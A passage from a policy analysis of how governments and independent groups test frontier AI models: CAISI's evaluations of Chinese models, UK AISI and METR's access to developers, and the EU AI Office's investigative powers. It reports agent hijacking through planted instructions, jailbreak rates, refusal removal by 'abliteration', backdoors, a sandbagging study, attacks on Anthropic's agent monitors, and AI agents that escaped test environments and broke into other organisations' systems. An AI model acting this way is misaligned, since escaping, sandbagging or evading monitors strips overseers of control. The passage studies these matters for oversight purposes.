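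The centre's mandate gives it an interest in the results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating "adversary" systems alongside ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Since the centre was renamed in 2025, every evaluation of a specific model on NIST's list of its publications has been of a Chinese model. De Mooy's sources reported that the administration told CAISI in early June 2026 to stop issuing public assessments. If so, the instruction evidently did not cover Chinese models, because CAISI published two more evaluations of them in July.

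### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The first evaluation, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other agencies. According to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to the model a business would download, without any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service.

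CAISI reprinted the main capability scores that December. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best of the three Chinese models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only American model in the table with open weights.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
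| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 82.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 82.3 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

The best American model outscored DeepSeek's V3.1 on every benchmark, by a wide margin in hacking and a narrow one in general knowledge. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks. A company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't choose GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so for that company the results favoured DeepSeek on most subjects.

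The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and planted malicious instructions in the material they handled. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

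The political test consisted of 190 sensitive questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but this ratio does not show how often they did so. A later test did measure frequency, for a different model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. These tests covered only one government's propaganda, so they cannot show which models are politically neutral.

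### What Lutnick said it showed

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

The first claim is accurate for hacking but exaggerated for general knowledge, where V3.1 was 1.2 points behind. The second goes well beyond the measurements, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models and had no evidence about foreign AI in general. Its finding that those models were easier to attack in a simulation is a good reason not to give them access to a company's email, but CAISI did not find that the models had harmed anyone or that DeepSeek had sabotaged them. Daily Security Review reports that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested.

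CAISI's own summary also overstated its finding on cost. It listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, because one American model matched V3.1's performance for 35 per cent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's leading model. The comparison shows that one American model was better value, but not how DeepSeek's costs compared with those of other American models.

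Three months later, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi matched V3.1's score on Cybench but scored 50.5 on CVE-Bench, compared with V3.1's 36.7. On one of the two mathematics tests, it scored 93.1, higher than any American model in the comparison.

### How the method changed in 2026

CAISI (2026) explained its choices more fully in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May. It had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

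CAISI also stated its rule for choosing which American models to compare with V4 on cost. It excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that companies charge for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published this result even though it weakened the previous year's message, which is some evidence that its staff report what they find.

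CAISI's main finding was that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. It calculated this with a method from educational testing, which assigns each model *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then checked when American models had reached V4's ability.

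A lead of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. Each score combines results from five subjects, and the gap between the models varied widely among them. V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind on PortBench, a test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI weighted the subjects equally, and other weights would have produced a different lag.

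DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen during training. However, outsiders can't rerun one of these tests, PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private to prevent developers from training on it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, gives the fullest account of CAISI's methods. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in capability to an American model released six months earlier. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. Unlike the 2025 evaluation, the report contains no test of political content.

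The GLM-5.2 report also shows how much a prompt can affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models in mathematics, but a tester who left out the prompt could have reported that it was behind.

CAISI tested the closed American models' capabilities with the developers' filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do, and tested their safeguards on the public versions, with the filters on. Each choice makes sense separately, but together they make the American models look better than they are, at least in hacking, because no product on general sale combines the unfiltered versions' abilities with the public versions' protections. CAISI tested the Chinese models without added filters throughout, since somebody who downloads a model gets none.

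### Repeating the hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provided the first good check on CAISI's findings. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on its own narrow hacking tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 in longer simulated attacks. It put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This narrowing fits poorly with The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which reported on the V4 evaluation, although UK AISI's figures cover only hacking.

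The two institutes then jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes used much more careful language than was used in 2025, noting that the network had no active defenders and that their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

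Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. But Z.ai largely agrees about the model's abilities, and writes on its download page, *GLM-5.3*, that these abilities developed "faster than we expected".

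Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own test of GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and the benchmark runs the code and measures how much control it gains.

At first GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers read the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted its code for scoring. They changed three settings, which mainly controlled whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 3.37.

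The table shows the published ExploitBench results as percentages of the maximum score.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | About 61 (best of three attempts) |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24 | |
| Z.ai | | About 54 |

The Japanese testers explained away a bad result after seeing it, as Biogen did when it blamed the dosing for aducanumab's failure in one trial, but the testers could check their explanation at once by running the test again. Because they changed all three settings together, they don't know which one mattered. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher at least partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

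An authority that had stopped at the 3.8 per cent result would have declared a dangerous model nearly harmless. Anyone could have caught that mistake with GLM-5.3, for an estimated $679 in usage fees and about 74 hours of running time, whereas only the developer and a few invited testers could have caught it with a closed model.

The testers' agreement confirms the model's score but doesn't establish how much of a threat the model poses. They all used the same benchmark, which is built on publicly known flaws, so the solutions may have been in the model's training data. The benchmark also runs V8 outside the browser, without the barriers that protect a real user. The security company Irregular ran a more informative test, using multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of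 the 13 attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

CAISI's findings on safeguards and hijacking are harder to repeat exactly because the main benchmarks are private. Outsiders can write their own tests, as Anthropic did, but if the results differ, nobody can tell whether the model or the questions caused the difference.

### Complete access to the weights, but only black-box tests

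CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, which gave it full white-box access, but it tested the model only by giving it questions and tasks. Its published evaluations of the DeepSeek and Kimi models also report only behaviour.

This matters most for safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals by "abliteration", finding the pattern in its activations associated with refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. CAISI did not test any abliterated models. It acknowledged that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, and that the safeguards of any open-weight model can be circumvented. This includes gpt-oss, so resistance to jailbreaks matters less for open-weight models than the 2025 comparison implied.

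The omission probably made little difference for hacking, since GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI counted refusals. It could matter more for biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions and CAISI measured how detailed its answers were but not whether they were correct.

CAISI's mandate also covers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a certain word or situation appears. Asking ordinary questions is unlikely to reveal one, just as investigators in the UK sandbagging game could not rely on finding the password by chance. Searching the model's internals might work better, though no method is reliable yet. CAISI has reported no such search in these evaluations, so they are not evidence for or against a backdoor in any of the models. Researchers elsewhere can still look for one, because Z.ai and DeepSeek cannot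 take back the weights they have released.

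## Testing that depends on the company's consent: the UK AI Security Institute and METR

Most American frontier models, unlike the Chinese models that CAISI downloaded, run only on computers their developers control, so an outsider needs the developer's consent to test one before release. UK AISI and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, are two of the most experienced outside testers, and both work on those terms. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. Meanwhile, Anthropic was letting METR see more of its internal data than METR had expected, but it later stopped METR from publishing most of the best evidence.

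### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023, building on a taskforce it had given £100 million. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

UK AISI's technical work includes hacking tests of Chinese models, some run alone and some with CAISI. In its best-known white-box study, the sandbagging game, the investigators misjudged most of the models. UK AISI published that result even though it showed how unreliable the methods were, which is a reason to take its other results seriously.

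The UK AI Security Institute has no legal right to test anyone's model. Developers give it access voluntarily, and sometimes only briefly. In 2025 it had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### The models withheld in September 2026

Early that month Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its newest model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had announced that only selected American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

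On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the same official as saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

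The security argument has some force for Mythos 5.1. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government software, it makes sense to repair them before more people get the model. The argument is weaker for a model that is about to go on sale, because British testers can then use it as ordinary customers. Without early access, they lose the chance to warn anybody before the launch, and perhaps the chance to test the model without its filters. METR, a private group, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on launch day, while an allied government's testers had reportedly not tested the model.

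On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). By then, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

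UK AISI still needs the company's permission, and the September request shows that it needs the US government's too. It lost access despite no reported wrongdoing on its part. That makes it hard for the institute to promise to retest a model when new evidence appears.

### What "access" can include

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can give an outside tester: use of the model, information about it, and time. They group the first two into three levels, summarised below.

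| Level | Use of the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: questions and answers, in some cases with the filters off and the chain of thought visible | Minimal, such as a list of the safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A large jump in capability |
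| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations, and freedom to choose how fine-tuning changes the weights | Comprehensive, such as complete internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Grey-box access is the new category here. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of starting its answer to a forbidden request with "Sure" instead of a refusal. A black-box tester would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. A grey-box tester, who can read the probabilities of the next token, could find it by asking once.

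Charnock and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With so little time, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests, and they usually can't rerun one that failed. Japan's testers needed a rerun to get a sound result for GLM-5.3.

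More of one kind of access cannot fully make up for a lack of another. A tester with only black-box access to the model may miss a backdoor even after reading all the training data, and a tester given thousands of pages of documents will not read them all in a week.

Developers worry that testers will leak trade secrets or ways to defeat their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually manage this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and having them sign confidentiality agreements. But a confidentiality agreement can also limit what testers publish. The three categories do not cover such limits, which turned out to be the most important restriction at Anthropic.

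### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models help build their successors, the models' capabilities may grow faster than the company's safety work, and outsiders who see only the released models will find out late.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, computing use, staff numbers and employee surveys. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

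This arrangement doesn't match any of the three levels in the table. METR had plenty of time and a great deal of information, but couldn't use the newest models. That was reasonable for this question, because a company's rate of progress is easier to determine from its records than by querying one model. But it meant that METR relied on scores Anthropic supplied.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

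Outsiders can best follow the part of the argument that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. Its main estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the choice of scale adds more. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but the distance between them depends on assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. If a different assumption turns each score *s* into *f*(*s*), it multiplies the ratio by roughly *f*′(*s*₂)/*f*′(*s*₁), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are typical scores from the earlier and later periods. A scale that stretches the high scores therefore makes recent progress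 look faster. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on the comparison group, falling to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic had progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The unreleased models were important to the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in pace. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. Outsiders cannot test those models, and METR had not used them either.

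METR was confident that Anthropic's growing computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of it by October 2026. One researcher said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this figure little weight, because someone who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run.

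### The risk report and the S-1

Anthropic had already published its own account of this in August, in a 186-page risk report that rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company sounded less sure of that rating than before, partly because its models scored too well on its best tests for the tests to show further progress.

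In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

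The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for research sped up by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote separately that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

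METR published its review on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic therefore accepted that it was over the threshold without saying that its August report had been wrong. EPA did something similar when it dropped the endangerment finding on legal grounds and did not revisit the science. The timing suggests that METR's review influenced the filing, but Anthropic also had another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over a misleading S-1.

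The twofold threshold is also hard to apply, because the best public measurement cannot reliably distinguish a 1.5-fold speed-up from a 2.8-fold one. Neither Anthropic nor METR could use that measurement to show whether the company was just above or just below the threshold. A company in that position should report the range and act before its central estimate reaches the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

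Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether its own findings depended on the missing information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though it let them share their main conclusions about risk. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not clearly describe some of the missing items without revealing their contents.

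This was a marked change from the spring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Readers of the November assessment can check some of its argument by trying different scales for the public models' scores and seeing how much the estimate changes. As Anthropic releases more models, outsiders can also compare the new scores with the trend METR described. But the public cannot verify the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Nor can it check METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This conclusion may be the most important one for anyone deciding whether governments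 need to act soon.

METR said readers had to rely on its judgement on these points "much more than would be ideal". It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The redactions did the most harm where the evidence was this uncertain, because an independent group might well have interpreted it differently.

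Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

The explanation is plausible, because if METR had published which training methods were working, competitors could have copied them and added to the acceleration that worried METR. But the same secrets are valuable to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protected the public or the business.

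The reason also applies much better to some kinds of evidence than to others. A description of a training technique helps a competitor. A bare figure for how much the research has sped up, or a statement that a certain bottleneck has not appeared, usually helps much less. A competitor might still learn something from knowing that an approach works at all, but Anthropic could have explained its decision for each broad kind of evidence.

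Concern about competitors does not justify keeping the redacted evidence from a government. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A second evaluator could also read the full version and publish only whether it agrees with METR. Unlike METR, the EU officials who read confidential glyphosate studies worked for public authorities that could demand them.

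In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more generally to private review. An auditor normally checks a company's claims against an agreed standard. No such standard exists for the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make claims in a form that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. An endorsement from an evaluator who has seen secret evidence may reassure people about one company for now, but other researchers learn little from it about how to judge the next case.

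### Shared staff, free computing and the next invitation

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Other developers have also given METR access and tokens. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably pay for much of its computing if it had to. But it can only get access to an unreleased model from the developer.

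Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as one requirement for evaluators and rules out owning shares in the company, which would prevent a financial conflict of interest but not a social one.

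People also move between the laboratories and the organisations that test their models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, previously worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist. Neither organisation has published figures on how many of its staff come from laboratories or leave to join them. Laboratories can generally pay much more than a government or a nonprofit, so a tester who might want to work at one later has a reason to avoid antagonising it. Having friends at a company can also make testers more likely to believe its explanations.

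An authority would still do better to hire former laboratory staff, but keep them off reviews of recent employers and make them disclose personal ties. Until recently, almost the only way to learn how frontier models are trained was to work for a company that trains them. Someone without that experience may not know which records to ask for, or notice when a test has gone wrong. If an authority barred everyone with industry ties, its testers would be independent of the companies but might have to accept whatever the companies told them.

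METR's published work suggests that its staff do use their expertise to challenge companies' claims. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one, and the survey was too small to reveal much. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

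These findings show that METR does not simply repeat what it is told. But it agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in both of its reviews of automated research, and it acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would fail if a developer deliberately tried to game them.

The need for access may influence evaluators more than friendship does. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and needed the company's cooperation for each. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. No evidence has emerged that METR softened a conclusion to avoid this. The pressure could instead affect choices that readers never see, such as which documents evaluators don't request or how hard they contest a redaction.

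Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Like the evaluators, bank supervisors get to know the people they oversee and depend on staff to explain the records. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away. If it refuses to hand over a document, they can use legal powers to get it, whereas METR can only tell the public that Anthropic refused.

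## The European AI Office's powers to investigate models

The European Commission can fine a company that refuses to let it examine a model, a power that UK AISI and METR lack. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its first inquiries concern AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

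### From documents to fines

An investigation would normally start with documents and could end in a fine. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to judge whether the company is complying |
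| 92 | Evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so | The documents fall short, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request a fix, a restriction, a withdrawal or a recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act already requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a company for a careless or misleading answer even if nothing is wrong with the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents national governments, before evaluating a model.

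Article 93 lets the Commission make "requests", and a company that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, so as written it requires more evidence to request a fix than to have a model taken off the market. EU judges would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

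None of these articles lets officials enter a company's offices or seize its computers. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 but still won't have seen the model. The American government could also ask developers to withhold a new model from the Commission, as it did with UK AISI in September. The developers would then have to choose between their own government's request and European law.

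### Access to weights and activations

Article 92 allows access through APIs, the interfaces that software uses to query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the program that engineers write to train and run a model, and it does not normally include the weights. A company could therefore have argued that the Act does not provide access to a model's internals.

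The Commission answered most of that argument in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). These list access to the weights and to the computers that host the model, as well as access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activations are part of a model's state while it answers, so the phrase seems to cover both reading them with a probe and changing them by steering, although the word "activations" does not appear. Access can also extend to everything the company's own employees have, which is close to what Apollo Research wants for outside testers.

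A developer could still argue in court that procedural rules may fill in the details of the Act but not extend it. The argument looks weak because the list in Article 92 is open-ended, but no court has ruled on it. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation. If the AI Office suspected a model of sandbagging, it could easily justify asking for the weights to fine-tune it, since fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the UK game. Access to search for deceptive aims would be harder to justify, because no method for finding them has known error rates.

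The rules also let the Commission set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so that a company can't slow the testing down. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. American officials who test on Anthropic's machines have no published protection of that kind.

### The company's right to reply

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that an earlier draft allowed only 14 days. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence.

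The company also receives every document that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted, but they can't see the internal papers of the Commission or its scientific advisers. Even so, a developer would learn far more than the US government told Anthropic in June.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The procedural rules set no minimum time for the developer to reply at this stage. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had complied.

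If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the information the company supplied was incomplete or wrong, or if the risks from the model change significantly. The power to reopen cases suits AI models because a model that seemed harmless may become dangerous when someone connects it to better tools.

### The scientific panel

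The Act also gives the AI Office a panel of outside scientists. The European Commission invited applications in 2025 from people with a doctorate or equivalent experience. It appointed 60 members in June 2026, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). At least four-fifths must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no more than three may come from any one of them. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

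*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the conflict-of-interest rules. Former laboratory staff can join, but during their two-year terms members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant ones of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

The Commission applies a broader test to experts it appoints to evaluate a particular model. It must consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, ownership or resources. The test would cover some ties that the panel's rules leave members to declare themselves, such as a contract between a developer and a member's employer. The model's developer can also object to an expert it considers unqualified or biased.

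The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". Under Article 90, it can send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give facts and reasons, and a simple majority of members must approve it (31 votes on a full panel). The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but the Act does not require it to. Members can begin work on an alert without being asked, unlike the FDA's advisory committees, which answer the FDA's questions.

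In other ways, the panel depends on the body it advises. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the Commission appoints the chair on the members' recommendation and chooses who works on each task. Members receive pay for tasks the AI Office requests, but the rules provide none for alerts they start themselves. To get information from a company, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can then refuse to send the request. The panel is therefore better protected from companies than from the Commission. Its members' names and opinions are public, with exceptions for secrets, but its meetings need not be open, whereas American law generally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings.

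The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At their first in-person meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and they discussed which topics to study first, including hacking, manipulation and weapons.

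Helping to write the questions gives the panel real influence. By contrast, the FDA's advisers on aducanumab never got to vote on the question that decided the drug's approval. But the Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, or whether the AI Office rejected any. Its account of the November meeting mentions no alert and no formal opinion. Nearly six months after their appointment, the members were still working out what to do, so no real disagreement with the Commission has yet tested their formal independence.

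### The Code of Practice

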